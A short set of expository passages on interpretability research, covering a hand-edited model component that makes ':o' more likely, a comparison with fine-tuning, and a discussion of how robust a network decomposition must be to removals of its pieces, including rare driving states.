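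One of their experiments used a component to predict the effect of editing the model. They found a component that was important when the model completed emoticons and edited that component's output vector by hand to favour the letter "o". The model then became more likely to write ":o". They chose this example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

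Bushnaq and colleagues think a decomposition need not withstand every possible removal of its pieces. If it has too little robustness, explanations of single decisions cannot be combined into an account of the whole network, because the pieces needed for one input may disrupt another. But requiring too much robustness would rule out decompositions that most people would consider correct, since an adversary can add up tiny, accidental effects from many inactive pieces until they change the output. They say they have no fully satisfying answer, but as a practical standard they suggest requiring robustness to the removals people will realistically make, on the inputs where they will make them.

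That seems reasonable, but for a policy the inputs should include rare states, such as an approaching ambulance, because a removal that is harmless in ordinary driving may change the policy's action in those states.
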